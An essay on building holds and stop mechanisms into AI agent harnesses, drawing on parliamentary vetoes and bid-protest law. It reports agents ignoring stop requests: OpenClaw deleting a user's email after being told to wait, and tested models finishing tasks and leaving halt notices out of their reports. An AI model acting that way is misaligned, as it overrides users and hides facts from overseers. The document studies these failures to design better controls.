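The main argument against automatic suspension is that the objector doesn't bear the losses from the delay. The winning bidder loses weeks of work during a stay, while the previous contractor may even earn money from a temporary extension. Under an injunction rule, the objector carries more of the risk, because the action continues while she prepares her request and may destroy what she wanted to protect. The German Code falls between these positions because a court can require the objector to provide security once an authority has ordered immediate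 execution.

### The customer records under both rules

Suppose the storage agent has announced the deletion for three o'clock, and the colleague reads the notice at ten to three. Under an automatic freeze, she objects in one sentence and the harness holds the deletion. The data team can ask for an override, but has to state in writing why the deletion can't wait a day. Saving $500 would be unlikely to qualify. The hold gives the reviewer time to check the access logs and ask the invoicing team.

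If the company freezes a deletion only when a reviewer grants a request, she has ten minutes to find the reviewer and make her case. A reviewer who follows *Winter* strictly would ask whether she is probably right. On the earlier figures, only 10.8 per cent of objections are correct, so her message alone would not be enough to get a freeze, even though a wrong deletion would cost $200,000.

A reviewer who followed Posner's formula instead would grant almost every request to freeze the deletion of data that has no backup. This would work almost like an automatic freeze, except that the agent might finish the deletion before the reviewer decided.

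The comparison below adds two rules to the earlier example, in which 60 of 555 objections are correct, a needless day of delay costs $500, and a wrong deletion costs $200,000 without a backup or $2,000 with one. It assumes that the reviewer can determine within a day whether an objection is correct.

Suppose that, under the freeze on application, half of the objectors reach the reviewer in time and a third of those with a correct objection can prove it. The reviewer then stops ten wrong deletions and mistakenly stops five sound ones. Now suppose that, under a hold of the kind Kalaydjieva suggested, every objection stops the deletion for one hour. Suppose also that in that hour the reviewer recognises half of the correct objections and wrongly extends the freeze to a full day for ten sound deletions.

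| Rule | Wrong deletions stopped, out of 60 | Cost without a backup | Cost with a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 0 | $12 million | $120,000 |
| Freeze on application | 10 | $10 million | $102,500 |
| One-hour hold, then a decision | 30 | $6 million | $75,000 |
| Automatic one-day freeze | 60 | $247,500 | $247,500 |

Without a backup, a freeze that objectors must apply for would have to stop 59 of the 60 wrong deletions to beat the automatic freeze. That is unrealistic if objectors have only minutes to act. With a backup, the one-hour hold does best because it costs only about $21 per sound deletion and gives the reviewer a chance to look.

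These totals leave out the cost of the reviewer's time. At $100 per review, 555 reviews cost $55,500, which makes the hold more expensive than no freeze for deletions with a good backup. The company should therefore use the hold for those deletions only if reviews are quick and cheap, for example because a program can search the access logs. For deletions without a backup, even $100 per review barely changes the comparison.

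## How an agent system carries out a freeze

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an AI agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program running on her Mac mini. She added, "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting her email. Her posts and screenshots, which Willison (2026) reproduces, show that at 6.00 pm she asked what it was doing. Between 6.01 and 6.03 she sent three messages telling it to stop, while it kept running deletion commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. She later wrote to the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all its processes, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

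Yue said that the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary to stay within the model's limit. The summary left out her instruction to wait.

Compaction explains why the deletions began, but not why they continued after she objected. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, the single word "stop". None of the messages in her screenshots was that word alone. If the readers were right, her messages didn't trigger the command because she had added other words to it. Users shouldn't have to remember exact wording while their email is being deleted, so a stop command needs its own button or channel.

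### Asking the model or blocking the call

An instruction in the conversation is only one of many pieces of text that influence what the model does next. A harness can at least keep it from getting lost. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions based mainly on one desktop program, recommends copying standing rules back from their source file after every summary. This keeps the rules available to the model, but the model may still not follow them.

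*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested how often agents obey a request to stop. During a routine server check, the agents received a notice to halt after their first or second command. Two OpenAI models carried on in all 40 runs. They never mentioned the notice in their reports when it appeared at the end of a command's output. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of runs.

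In a further test with six models, asking the agent to stop worked 23 per cent of the time, while a harness that ended the agent's loop when the notice arrived stopped all 120 runs. The harness's success was almost inevitable, because an agent can't act once the harness stops running its tools. The models tested are old, and newer ones may obey more often, but even 80 per cent obedience would be too low for the customer records. Of the 60 wrong deletions that colleagues contest in the earlier example, 12 would still go ahead, at a cost of $2.4 million.

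*Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes a small working version of a block in the harness. Lambert's personal assistant can read many of his records freely, but the harness treats every tool as able to change data unless it is labeled read-only. When the model calls a tool that can change data, the harness queues the call and asks Lambert to confirm it. The model cannot run the call directly, even if it forgets its instructions.

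A company can build its queue for announced deletions the same way, except that a call runs at the end of its waiting period if nobody has objected.

### Receiving an objection

The colleague who thinks billing uses the customer database should be able to object without using the agent's chat. The notice announcing the deletion can include a link with the action's number, which lets the harness match her objection to the deletion. Joshi recommends giving each approval request its own identifier for a similar reason, since an answer can otherwise be attached to a request the person never saw.

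She may also write without the link and mention only the database. The harness then has to find every pending action that affects the database, including any deletion the agent scheduled before finishing its job. If several actions match, it can hold them all until the reviewer picks the right one. In the earlier example, an extra hour's delay costs only about $21 per deletion.

The harness also has to check who sent the objection and who later releases the action. Khan (2026) built a system for holding back agents' actions, described in *Stop Means Stop*. A decision in this system can carry a code computed with a secret key, and the system ignores an approval without a valid code. Objecting could require less proof than releasing, because a forged objection wastes a day while a forged release could destroy the records. An ordinary company login may therefore be enough to object but not to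 release.

The harness should also tell the colleague immediately whether the deletion is on hold or has already run. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous activities, describes a train at Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013. Smoke filled a carriage and the passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked as designed, but nobody told them so and the doors stayed shut, and about thirteen people, some of them children, climbed out onto the track. A colleague who hears nothing might also do something drastic, such as switching off the database server.

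### The race between objection and execution

Suppose her objection arrives a tenth of a second before three o'clock, just as the harness is about to start the deletion. If one part of the program records objections and another starts deletions, both actions may go through. She would then get a message that the deletion is on hold while the harness deletes the records.

The usual remedy is to keep a single status for each action and let only one part of the program change it at a time. To start the deletion, the harness must change the deletion's status from "pending" to "started", and this change fails if the status is already "frozen". If the deletion has already started, the objector's attempt to freeze it fails, and she learns that she was too late. The harness has to make this check before every tool call. Joshi warns that with only one check per step, a call can still run after someone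 has pressed stop.

Khan tested five common toolkits for building agents that can pause for approval before an action. In all five, another action running in parallel with the paused one could still take effect while a person was deciding. Khan then ran four live models on three tasks that tended to produce this problem, and it occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. The problem is probably rarer in ordinary work, because on tasks from an independent benchmark the models mostly made their changes one at a time.

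Khan's remedy is a gate, a small separate program that every action with outside effects must pass through. The gate holds each action until someone approves or rejects it, and blocks a rejected action if the agent submits it again. It also blocks late actions from a cancelled job. With the gate, none of the 1,200 runs had the problem, and each change took about a millisecond longer. If the gate breaks down, the tools must not act.

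The gate can't stop an action that doesn't pass through it. The company should therefore give the database password to the gate, not the agent, and keep any other copies out of the agent's reach. PocketOS lost its database through a token left in an unrelated file. Khan also tested operating-system rules that let tools contact only the gate. Under these rules, if a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, the tool fails with an error instead of running unchecked.

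Even a perfect gate is useless to someone who hears about the deletion too late. Let n be the time a notice takes to reach her, r the time she needs to read it and object, and s the time the harness needs to record her objection. The freeze works only if

n + r + s < T

where T is the time from the notice to the point after which nobody can undo the action. An automated check may need a few seconds in total, while a person may need several hours. If a reviewer has to order the freeze, T must also cover the reviewer's decision, which is why 49 minutes weren't enough for de Souza Ribeiro.

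The delay belongs just before the irreversible step, which may not be the job's first step. If the hosting company keeps deleted data for 48 hours, those hours also count towards T, provided an objection can cancel the final erasure.

### Saving the request and checking it again

Once the deletion is on hold, the harness has to store the request safely, possibly for days. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes how a business system with 85 tools does this for the 20 that require approval. When an agent calls one of them, the system saves a snapshot of the tool's name, its inputs, the records involved and the risk assessment. It then notifies the approver and gives the agent a reference number and an estimated waiting time, so the agent can work on something else.

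If the approver agrees, the system restores the snapshot and continues from where it stopped. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reasons. The same procedure would work for a freeze, with the reviewer in the approver's place.

Saving the exact request prevents the model from writing the command again after the review and getting it slightly wrong. Lambert's harness also ties each approval to the approved request, byte for byte, and the approval expires after at most ten minutes.

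A snapshot preserves the command, but the database can change while the command waits. If a reviewer examines the access logs on Monday and releases the deletion on Tuesday, a developer may have connected a new billing program in the meantime. Another agent may have deleted the backup, raising the cost of a mistake from $2,000 to $200,000. The reviewer's approval would still look valid because the command is unchanged.

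The harness has to check the conditions again before it resumes a suspended action. Pan and Hou's system checks the agent's permissions and the level of risk before it suspends a call, and those results can be out of date by the time the approver responds. Khan says explicitly that the gate does not guarantee the data is current. The software hold in *Testing Agentic Service Systems* repeats all its checks before it lets an action proceed.

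For the customer records, the harness could store the request with the number of records, the time of the last read and the date of the newest backup. If there were 40,000 records on Monday and 40,350 on Tuesday, somebody is still adding customers, and the deletion should go back to the reviewer. The harness has to check for such changes immediately before the deletion, ideally with the database briefly locked, so that nothing can change in between.

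After resuming, an agent may also pay an invoice twice if the connection was lost. To prevent this, Pan and Hou's system gives each change a key. If a request repeats a key within 24 hours, the system returns the first result without making the change again.

If the reviewer upholds the objection, the harness cancels the call and informs the model. Joshi recommends a message that names who refused and states that the action did not happen, because a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. Joshi leaves open whether the clearer message prevents them.

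### One action, its consequences or the whole agent

Suppose the storage agent plans to delete the customer database, cancel the database's storage contract, and email the finance team about the savings. The colleague objects only to the deletion. If the harness freezes only the deletion, the agent may still cancel the contract, and the storage provider will then erase the records anyway.

| What the freeze covers | What stops in this example | What can go wrong |
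|---|---|---|
| One action | The deletion | The agent cancels the contract and the records are lost |
| The action and everything that depends on it | The deletion, the cancellation and the email | The harness overlooks a dependency |
| The whole agent | All of its work, including unrelated files | Other jobs are late or left half finished |

The middle option fits this objection best, but it is the hardest to build because the harness has to identify which actions depend on the deletion. The agent can list them, though it may miss some. Freezing the database itself is more reliable. The harness then holds every action that would alter the database or end the contract that pays for it, including a second command to delete the same records.

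Claude Code takes the narrowest approach. Its harness denies only the one action, lets the agent look for a safer route, and hands over to a person only after three denials in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic chose this design partly because the automated check makes mistakes. It wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless calls, so a job with 100 such calls has about a one in three chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are unrelated. Ending the job each time would make long tasks impractical, whereas after a denial the agent usually needs only a single retry.

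At the same error rate, an agent would have to make about 5,000 harmless calls on average to get 20 wrongful denials by chance. An agent that reaches either limit has probably been attempting something it shouldn't, although the check may be repeating the same mistake.

Moving the records to cheaper storage might be safer for the storage agent, and it would save most of the money without deleting anything. Below those limits, nobody reviews the deletion or finds out whether the objection was right. That is acceptable for an automated check that makes thousands of small decisions, but a colleague who objects should get a reviewer the first time.

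Freezing the whole agent makes sense when the objection concerns the agent itself, as Yue's did by 6.03 pm. A single contested action is weak evidence that someone has hijacked the agent. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents exceeded their authority in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressures, compared with 17.6 per cent in response to malicious instructions. An agent that continues after its user has told it to stop gives a stronger reason for a full freeze, because the user can no longer count on it to respect a narrower limit.

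Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the commands it has already started. Joshi pressed stop during a 30-second command in one mode of the desktop harness. The harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end in all three trials. To stop everything, the system must also stop any helper agents and withdraw open approval requests. Otherwise, somebody could click "allow" an hour later and trigger an action that everyone thought had been cancelled.

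### Stopping halfway

A freeze can do damage if it stops a job partway through. Database designers have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. When money moves between accounts in two separate databases, one database has to subtract the amount and the other has to add it. Stopping after the subtraction but before the addition would leave the money in neither account.

A procedure called two-phase commit prevents this. In the first phase, a coordinating program checks whether each database can make its part of the change. A database that can do so saves the change in a form it can complete later and locks the affected records. If any database can't, the coordinator aborts the whole transaction and no balance changes. If all of them can, the coordinator records the decision to go ahead, and each database completes its part in the second phase.

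A single "no" stops the transaction, much as an objection would under an automatic freeze, but only until the coordinator has decided. After that, one database may already have subtracted the money, and stopping the other would cause the loss that the procedure is meant to prevent. Anyone who objects at that stage has to wait until the transfer is complete and then ask for it to be reversed.

The locks are also a problem for a long freeze. Once a database has confirmed that it can make a change, it must keep the records locked until it receives the outcome. This normally takes a fraction of a second, but if the coordinator fails or a reviewer takes a day to decide, nobody else can change those records until then. The colleague wanted to protect the billing team, but her objection would stop them from correcting a customer's address or marking an invoice as paid.

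The harness should therefore freeze the deletion before anything is locked. Without a lock, the database can change during the review, so the conditions need a second check. Many outside services that agents use, such as email, don't offer two-phase commit. With those, the agent has to put the irreversible step last or rely on compensating steps, as in a saga.

European law recognises that an abrupt stop can be dangerous. As Perez notes, Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk AI system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Like the two-person rule for biometric matches, this requirement won't apply before December 2027. Perez points out that such provisions rarely define a safe state. He surveyed 40 AI governance instruments, of which seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully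 explains what a stop must preserve or when the system may start again.

Older technologies have more detailed procedures for stopping. In a chemical plant, cutting the power can release heat and pressure that the running process was keeping under control, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. On modern trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, the train keeps moving, and the driver decides whether to stop or continue to the next platform, where people can get off.

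An agent's job can have safe stopping points. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to cheaper storage. It copies them, takes the billing software offline, connects the software to the new copy, brings it back online and finally deletes the original. It can safely stop after making the copy. If an objection arrives while billing is offline, the harness should let the agent bring the software back online and then suspend the deletion. Somebody has to mark these stopping points before the job starts, because there will be no time to work them out when an objection arrives.

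If a job stops at a bad moment, the reviewer has to find out which steps it finished. Before starting any call that could change something, Joshi's harness records the call. After a crash, the harness marks any call without a result as "outcome unknown, check before repeating".

A mass deletion like Yue's can be stopped at any point, because each email the agent hasn't deleted is one she doesn't have to recover. Killing every process on the machine was the right way to stop it, and she should have been able to do that from her phone.

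## How long a freeze lasts: suspensive vetoes and time limits

Once the harness has put the deletion of the customer records on hold, something has to end the hold. The reviewer may answer within an hour, or may be ill or never open the message, and each day of delay costs the company $500 if the deletion was sound. Parliaments have a similar problem with the *suspensive veto*, an objection that delays a decision without defeating it. Their rules set how long the delay lasts and what the other side has to do to override the objection.

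### The House of Lords

The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, could once permanently reject any bill. By convention it left taxes and spending alone, but in 1909 it blocked the government's budget, and the Parliament Act 1911 took away its veto. According to the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts*, the reasoning is that the Lords may ask the elected House of Commons to reconsider, but the Commons should have the final say.

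The Lords can delay a money bill, which deals with taxation or public spending, for one month. After that it can become law without their approval.

For most other bills, the Commons has to pass the same bill again, under conditions explained in the Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024). The 1911 Act required the Commons to pass a bill in three successive sessions, which usually last about a year each, and an amending Act of 1949 cut this to two. At least a year must separate the Commons' first main vote on the bill in the first session from its final vote in the second. The Lords must also receive the bill at least a month before each session ends. Together these conditions let the Lords delay a bill for at least 13 months. Once the Speaker, who chairs the Commons, certifies that the Commons has met the conditions, the bill becomes law unless the Commons decides otherwise.

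The Commons has passed seven laws in this way since 1911, including the 1949 Act. The most recent was the Hunting Act 2004. UK Parliament lists three more bills that the Lords agreed to after the Commons introduced them a second time. These counts probably understate the effect, because the Lords often back down in the first session, knowing they would lose in the second. The Hansard Society thinks nobody can accurately estimate how often this happens.

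The Lords keep their full veto over any bill to extend a Parliament beyond five years, presumably because a Commons that could postpone elections would no longer answer to the voters. A harness needs a similar exception. If an agent proposes to switch off the freeze or widen its own permissions, that action should never run just because a time limit has expired, since nobody may be able to stop the agent's next action.

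### When a delay becomes a block

The French constitution of 1791 replaced Louis XVI's absolute veto with a suspensive one, which ended only if the next two legislatures passed the same law again. That would have taken four to six years, which in the middle of a revolution was in practice a refusal. France abolished the monarchy in 1792, before any of his vetoes could run out.

A much shorter delay can also block an action if little time is left. In early 2024 the British government was trying to pass a bill that declared Rwanda a safe country for asylum seekers. Parliament had to dissolve by 17 December, about nine months later, so the Hansard Society's *Two houses go to war* concluded that the government could not use the Parliament Act to override the Lords before the election. The Lords gave way in April, but they could have stopped the bill for the rest of that Parliament. A one-day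 freeze would likewise block an agent's bid that is due this afternoon. The harness should therefore record when each pending action stops being useful and set the reviewer's deadline before that.

A delay can also change the decision. In 2025 the Commons passed, by a majority of 23, a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales apply for an assisted death. The bill ran out of time in the Lords, which counts as a rejection. *The assisted dying bill* (England and Fox, 2026) sets out how the Commons could override the Lords by passing the bill again. But on 11 September 2026 the Commons rejected an almost identical bill by 286 votes to 270 (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*).

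Opponents can say that the delay gave the Commons time to reconsider, and supporters can answer that an unelected chamber wore down support for the bill. The vote doesn't show who is right. But if the bill had become law automatically after 13 months, it would have done so even though the Commons no longer supported it. So it matters a good deal whether a freeze ends automatically after a set time or only when the proposer confirms that they still want the action.

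### Minority rights in Denmark

The Danish parliament, the Folketing, has only one chamber, so the power to delay a bill belongs to a minority of its own members. The constitution, reproduced in the Constitute Project's *Denmark 1953* (1953), lets two-fifths of the members (72 of 179) postpone a bill's final reading until twelve weekdays after its second reading. Because the period runs from the second reading, a further request can't extend it. But unfinished bills lapse at the end of the parliamentary year, so a request in the last weeks could still defeat a bill.

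The minority can't postpone budget and other spending bills, government loans, grants of citizenship, expropriation or indirect taxes. In an emergency, it also can't postpone a bill that would lose its purpose if delayed. The exemptions cover indirect but not direct taxes, probably because two weeks' notice of a higher duty would let people stock up.

Section 73 provides a separate, stronger safeguard for expropriation bills, under which the state takes private property. Within three weekdays after such a bill passes, one-third of the members (60) can demand that it be held back until after a general election, and the new Folketing then has to pass it again. A smaller minority can thus impose a much longer delay, which doesn't end by itself. The owner must receive full compensation in any case, but money doesn't always make up for losing a home or a farm.

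One-third of the members can also demand a referendum on many kinds of bill, and the vote normally has to take place before the bill becomes law. In an emergency, the bill can become law at once, but it ceases to apply if the voters reject it. This suits a law with reversible effects, because the objectors still get their review.

### The emergency brake in European criminal law

Article 82(3) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) lets a single government delay draft EU laws on criminal procedure, such as rules on evidence or the rights of victims. A government that thinks a draft would affect "fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system" can ask for it to be referred to the European Council, where the national leaders meet. The request alone automatically suspends the legislative procedure. Article 83(3), in the treaty's *Part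 Three Union Policies and Internal Actions*, has a parallel provision for laws that define crimes and penalties.

The brake's effect depends on whether the leaders reach a consensus within four months. If they do, they send the draft back and the suspension ends. If they don't, nine or more states can go ahead among themselves without the objector. The article has no rule for a disagreement in which fewer than nine states want to continue. Since a consensus needs the objecting state too, that state can keep the law from applying to itself, but nine willing states can still adopt it.

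The equivalent for the customer records would be to delete only the tables that billing doesn't use. This works well when the harness can divide an action by who it affects. It doesn't help if the action is to switch off the whole server.

### What a time limit has to settle

| Delay | Length | What ends it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lords, money bill | One month | The calendar | The bill can become law |
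| Lords, most other bills | At least 13 months | The Commons passes the bill again | The bill fails |
| French king, 1791 | Four to six years | Two further legislatures pass the law | The law stays blocked |
| Denmark, final reading | Twelve weekdays | The calendar | The bill can go to its final reading, if the parliamentary year hasn't ended |
| Denmark, expropriation | Until after an election | The new Folketing passes the bill again | The bill fails |
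| EU criminal law | Four months to reach a decision | A consensus, or nine states going ahead alone | The article has no rule |

Freezes are shorter where waiting would do more harm. The Lords can delay money bills for one month and most others for over a year, because a government without a budget can't pay its staff. The rules in the last column matter more for agents, because an agent's reviewer may be absent. A company that sets only the length, as the EU article comes close to doing, won't have chosen what happens when a reviewer is away.

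Most of these rules also limit how often someone can object to the same proposal. The Lords, for example, can reject a bill only twice. Similarly, repeating a dismissed objection to the deletion shouldn't start a second freeze unless there is new evidence.

### When no reviewer answers

If nobody responds by the deadline, the harness can run the action, cancel it, or keep holding it and ask somebody else. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, rule out running an action that needs approval without a response. Their design for company agents checks each action against a set of rules, then allows it, denies it or suspends it until a person approves. If the approval request times out, the system either cancels the action or keeps holding it, depending on the company's configuration. The system also denies any action that no rule covers.

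In their banking example, a fraud-detection agent may place a temporary hold on a suspicious payment by itself, but it needs a fraud officer's approval to reject the payment or block the account. The example sets no limit on how long the hold can last. If the officer has gone home for the weekend, an innocent customer's rent may be stuck until Monday, so a hold can itself cause harm. The design passed all nine tests of its decisions, but none involved a timeout.

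Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists approval without a timeout as a common mistake, because an absent reviewer can then stall the agent indefinitely. It recommends that a request that times out go to a second reviewer or fall back to a "safe default", but leaves companies to work out which default is safe.

Escalation makes the default matter less because fewer cases reach it. If each reviewer fails to answer in time in 20 per cent of cases, a single reviewer would leave 111 of the 555 contested deletions in the earlier example to the default. If the harness then asks a deputy and after that a department head, and their absences are unrelated, only about four would reach it. With four hours allowed for each reviewer, the default would apply after 12 working hours. But absences cluster, and all three reviewers may be away on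 the day before a public holiday.

### Execution or cancellation

If nobody reviews a contested deletion in time, the company has to choose whether the harness carries it out or cancels it. On the earlier figures, 10.8 per cent of contested deletions are wrong, and each wrong deletion costs $200,000 without a backup or $2,000 with one. Suppose that when the harness cancels a sound deletion, the data team notices and proposes it again a week later, and that this costs $3,500.

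| What happens when the deadline passes | Expected loss without a backup | Expected loss with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion runs | $21,600 | $216 |
| The harness cancels it | $3,100 | $3,100 |

When a freeze expires, the deletion should therefore be cancelled if nobody could recover the records, and go ahead if a good backup exists. An indefinite freeze would also protect the records, but the company pays for every day of delay and may not notice. Cancelling at least sends the matter back to the people who want the storage space and have a reason to pursue it.

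Cancellation under this rule works much like the Lords' delay, because the data team can bring the same deletion back. A person on the team should have to resubmit it after reading the objection, because an agent that resubmits the request every morning hasn't reconsidered anything. The harness should also attach the old objection to the new request until a reviewer has dealt with it. Otherwise, if the colleague is on holiday when the second notice goes out, the deletion could run without anyone having answered her.

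The review can also continue after the recoverable deletion runs. If the company keeps the backup for 30 days, the reviewer has that long to find out whether billing needs the records, just as Danish voters can reject an emergency law that already applies. But the harness must then freeze the erasure of the backup. Otherwise, the deletion becomes irreversible after a month, even though the company chose its default for a recoverable one.

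The rule fails when waiting causes the permanent harm, as with the security patch. Cancelling the patch because the reviewer was at lunch would be the worse mistake, since an engineer can repair a broken payment system but nobody can recall stolen customer data. If the reviewer hasn't answered after about seven minutes, the freeze should end and the agent should install the patch. Raghav and colleagues give an example in which the opposite default is plainly right. An agent at a gas terminal may stop a transfer when it detects a leak, but needs a supervisor's approval to restart it. If the supervisor doesn't answer, the gas should stay off.

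The company therefore has to ask what would become permanent if the action went ahead and what would become permanent if it stayed frozen, then choose the default that somebody can still correct. Sometimes neither can be corrected. After a bidding deadline, for example, an agent can neither withdraw a binding bid nor submit one it held back. For such actions, the company needs a reviewer on call, or it has to decide in advance which loss it would rather risk.

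Any default outcome also gives one side a reason to delay the review. If contested deletions go ahead at the deadline, the data team gains by being slow to hand over the access logs, and if they are cancelled, billing gains by not answering the reviewer's questions. The reviewer can reduce this incentive by counting missing information against the side that has it, for instance by cancelling the deletion if the data team doesn't produce the logs. European merger control puts the pressure on the reviewer instead, since a merger counts as cleared if the Commission misses its deadline. That works for an office with full-time staff, but an employee who reviews deletions between other tasks may miss deadlines regularly.

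### How many objections a reviewer can handle

Reviewers also miss deadlines because they have too much to do, and this happens well before they reach their full capacity. Suppose a reviewer can decide μ objections a day on average and λ arrive. If they arrive at random, vary a lot in difficulty and wait their turn, the standard queueing result is

average time to a decision = 1 / (μ − λ)

share still undecided after t days = e^(−(μ − λ)t)

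For a reviewer who can decide ten objections a day, this gives

| Objections per day | Average time to a decision | Undecided after one day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 0.7% |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 14% |
| 9 | 1 day | 37% |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 61% |
| 10 or more | Keeps growing | Eventually almost all |

At nine objections a day, the reviewer still has some idle time, but more than a third of the decisions come after a one-day freeze has expired. Objections sometimes arrive in bunches, and a reviewer with so little slack takes a long time to catch up.

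The earlier estimate of $247,500 for an automatic one-day freeze assumed that the reviewer always answers in time. At nine objections a day, about 22 of the 60 correct objections would expire undecided. If the deletions then ran, the company would lose $4.4 million. If the harness cancelled them instead, it would also cancel about 182 sound deletions, and delaying those by a week would cost roughly $640,000 in total. These figures are somewhat too high, because a reviewer who drops expired cases gets through the remaining ones sooner.

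An equally fast second reviewer would cut the average time from a working day to about an hour, and almost no objection would miss the deadline. Passing late cases to a deputy who already has a full-time job helps much less, because the deputy soon has a backlog too. AWS advises companies to monitor the length of the approval queue for this reason, and to filter requests automatically before people see them. If a program that searches the access logs could settle four of the nine daily objections, the share of late decisions would fall from 37 per cent to under 1 per cent without a second reviewer.

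A reviewer who takes objections in the order they arrive may spend the morning on deletions of backed-up data while the freeze on an unrecoverable deletion runs out. A reviewer who sorts them by what happens when each freeze expires will handle the security patch first, because its freeze ends within minutes and the patch is then installed. Deletions that would be cancelled at expiry can wait until the afternoon.

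## Abuse of freezes and how to limit it

A reviewer who can decide ten objections a day copes well with five, as long as the people sending them want to protect something. Most mistaken objections are probably honest. Colleagues who object to a sound deletion often don't know enough about the database, and a better notice would prevent some of their mistakes. But explaining the facts won't stop a supplier who objects because each day of delay earns her money. A person who wants to paralyse the agent, or annoy the company into switching the freeze off, may send thousands of objections without caring about any of them.

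### When delay pays

Let g be what the objector gains from each day of delay, t the length of the freeze in days, c the cost of filing, s the chance of a penalty and F its size. A purely self-interested objector files when

g × t > c + s × F

Suppose an agent is about to cancel a supplier's contract. The supplier earns $300 for each working day the contract stays in force, and writing an objection takes $5 worth of her time. If the freeze lasts a day and the company catches one in five abusive objections, the penalty has to exceed $1,475 to deter her. If the reviewer answers within an hour, the supplier's gain falls to about $37.50, and a penalty of $163 is enough.

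Quick reviews deter abuse of freezes without the risk that honest people will be penalized. The colleague who worries about billing gains nothing personally if she is right, so even a small expected penalty gives her a reason to stay quiet, even though her message is worth about $21,000 to the company on average.

### Protests against government contracts

The company that loses the bidding for an American government contract is often the one already doing the work. The agency may extend the old contract or award a short "bridge" contract while the company's protest holds up the new one. Morgan Lewis' *Defense Funding and Policies Set for Next Year* (2025) points out that this could tempt the incumbent to protest just to keep the business for longer. Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025) says many people in the industry suspect that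 this happens, "whether true or not".

GAO, the audit office that reviews these protests, gives yearly counts in its *Bid Protest Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Decisions on the merits | Share of those upheld | Protests that brought some relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,897 | 581 | 15% | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 455 | 13% | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 608 | 31% | 57% |
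| 2024 | 1,803 | 386 | 16% | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 380 | 14% | 52% |

In 2025 GAO upheld 53 protests, about 3 per cent of those it closed. But roughly half of all protests got the protester something, mostly because the agency changed course before GAO ruled. Agencies don't have to explain why. Some will have found a real mistake, and others may have given in to avoid a long delay, so the share of protests that were justified could be anywhere from about 3 per cent to roughly half.

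Congress commissioned the research institute RAND to study possible abuse of bid protests. The resulting report, *Assessing Bid Protests of U.S. Department of Defense Procurements* (Arena, Persons and colleagues, 2018), covers fiscal years 2008 to 2016. Protests doubled in that time, but companies still challenged fewer than 0.3 per cent of defence procurements, according to the Professional Services Council's *RAND Corporation Releases Study on Defense Department Bid Protests* (2018). The law firm Pillsbury reports that more than 42 per cent of the protests were effective and that GAO closed them in 41 days on average. Capaccio (2018) writes in *RAND reviews Pentagon purchase protests by Boeing and others* that the 11 largest contractors filed relatively few protests and small businesses filed more than half.

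RAND inferred from the steady success rate that firms generally don't protest without merit. This is decent evidence against widespread abuse, but the rate is an average over all protesters, so abuse could still be common among incumbents, who gain the most from delay.

GAO later counted 2,301 protests across 143,503 defence procurements from 2020 to 2024, or 1.6 per cent. For contracts above $1 billion, the share was 7.4 per cent. This difference is consistent with the incentive calculation, in which companies protest more when more money is at stake. It is also consistent with honest disagreement, because a company that believes it was cheated has more reason to fight over a larger contract.

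### Making the loser pay

A 2017 law set up a pilot program in which large companies that lost a bid protest would repay the Defense Department's costs. Congress repealed it before the department had collected anything. In December 2024, Congress asked GAO to design a broader scheme that would also cover the contract winner's lost profits.

In its *Response to Section 885 of the FY2025 NDAA*, GAO (2025) offered two possible designs but advised against both. Small firms file more than 60 per cent of protests, and the risk of a large bill might stop them from protesting or even bidding. Companies that still bid would raise their prices to cover the risk. GAO would also have to spend time deciding who owed what, which could slow the reviews. The winner of a contract often loses time rather than profit, since the agency can usually delay the whole contract.

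GAO also objected to collecting its own costs from losing protesters, because people would suspect it of dismissing protests for the money. A company should keep forfeited deposits out of the reviewer's budget for the same reason.

Congress then chose a much narrower penalty. Section 875 of the defence act signed on 18 December 2025 lets the Defense Department withhold up to 5 per cent of what it pays an incumbent during a protest-related extension. According to Harrison's *Section 875 of the FY2026 NDAA* (2026), the company forfeits the money only if GAO's final decision is to dismiss its protest for lacking any reasonable legal or factual basis. The department had told GAO that the costs of such a rule would outweigh the benefits, but its leadership also asked Congress for power to penalise losing incumbents, according to *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition*.

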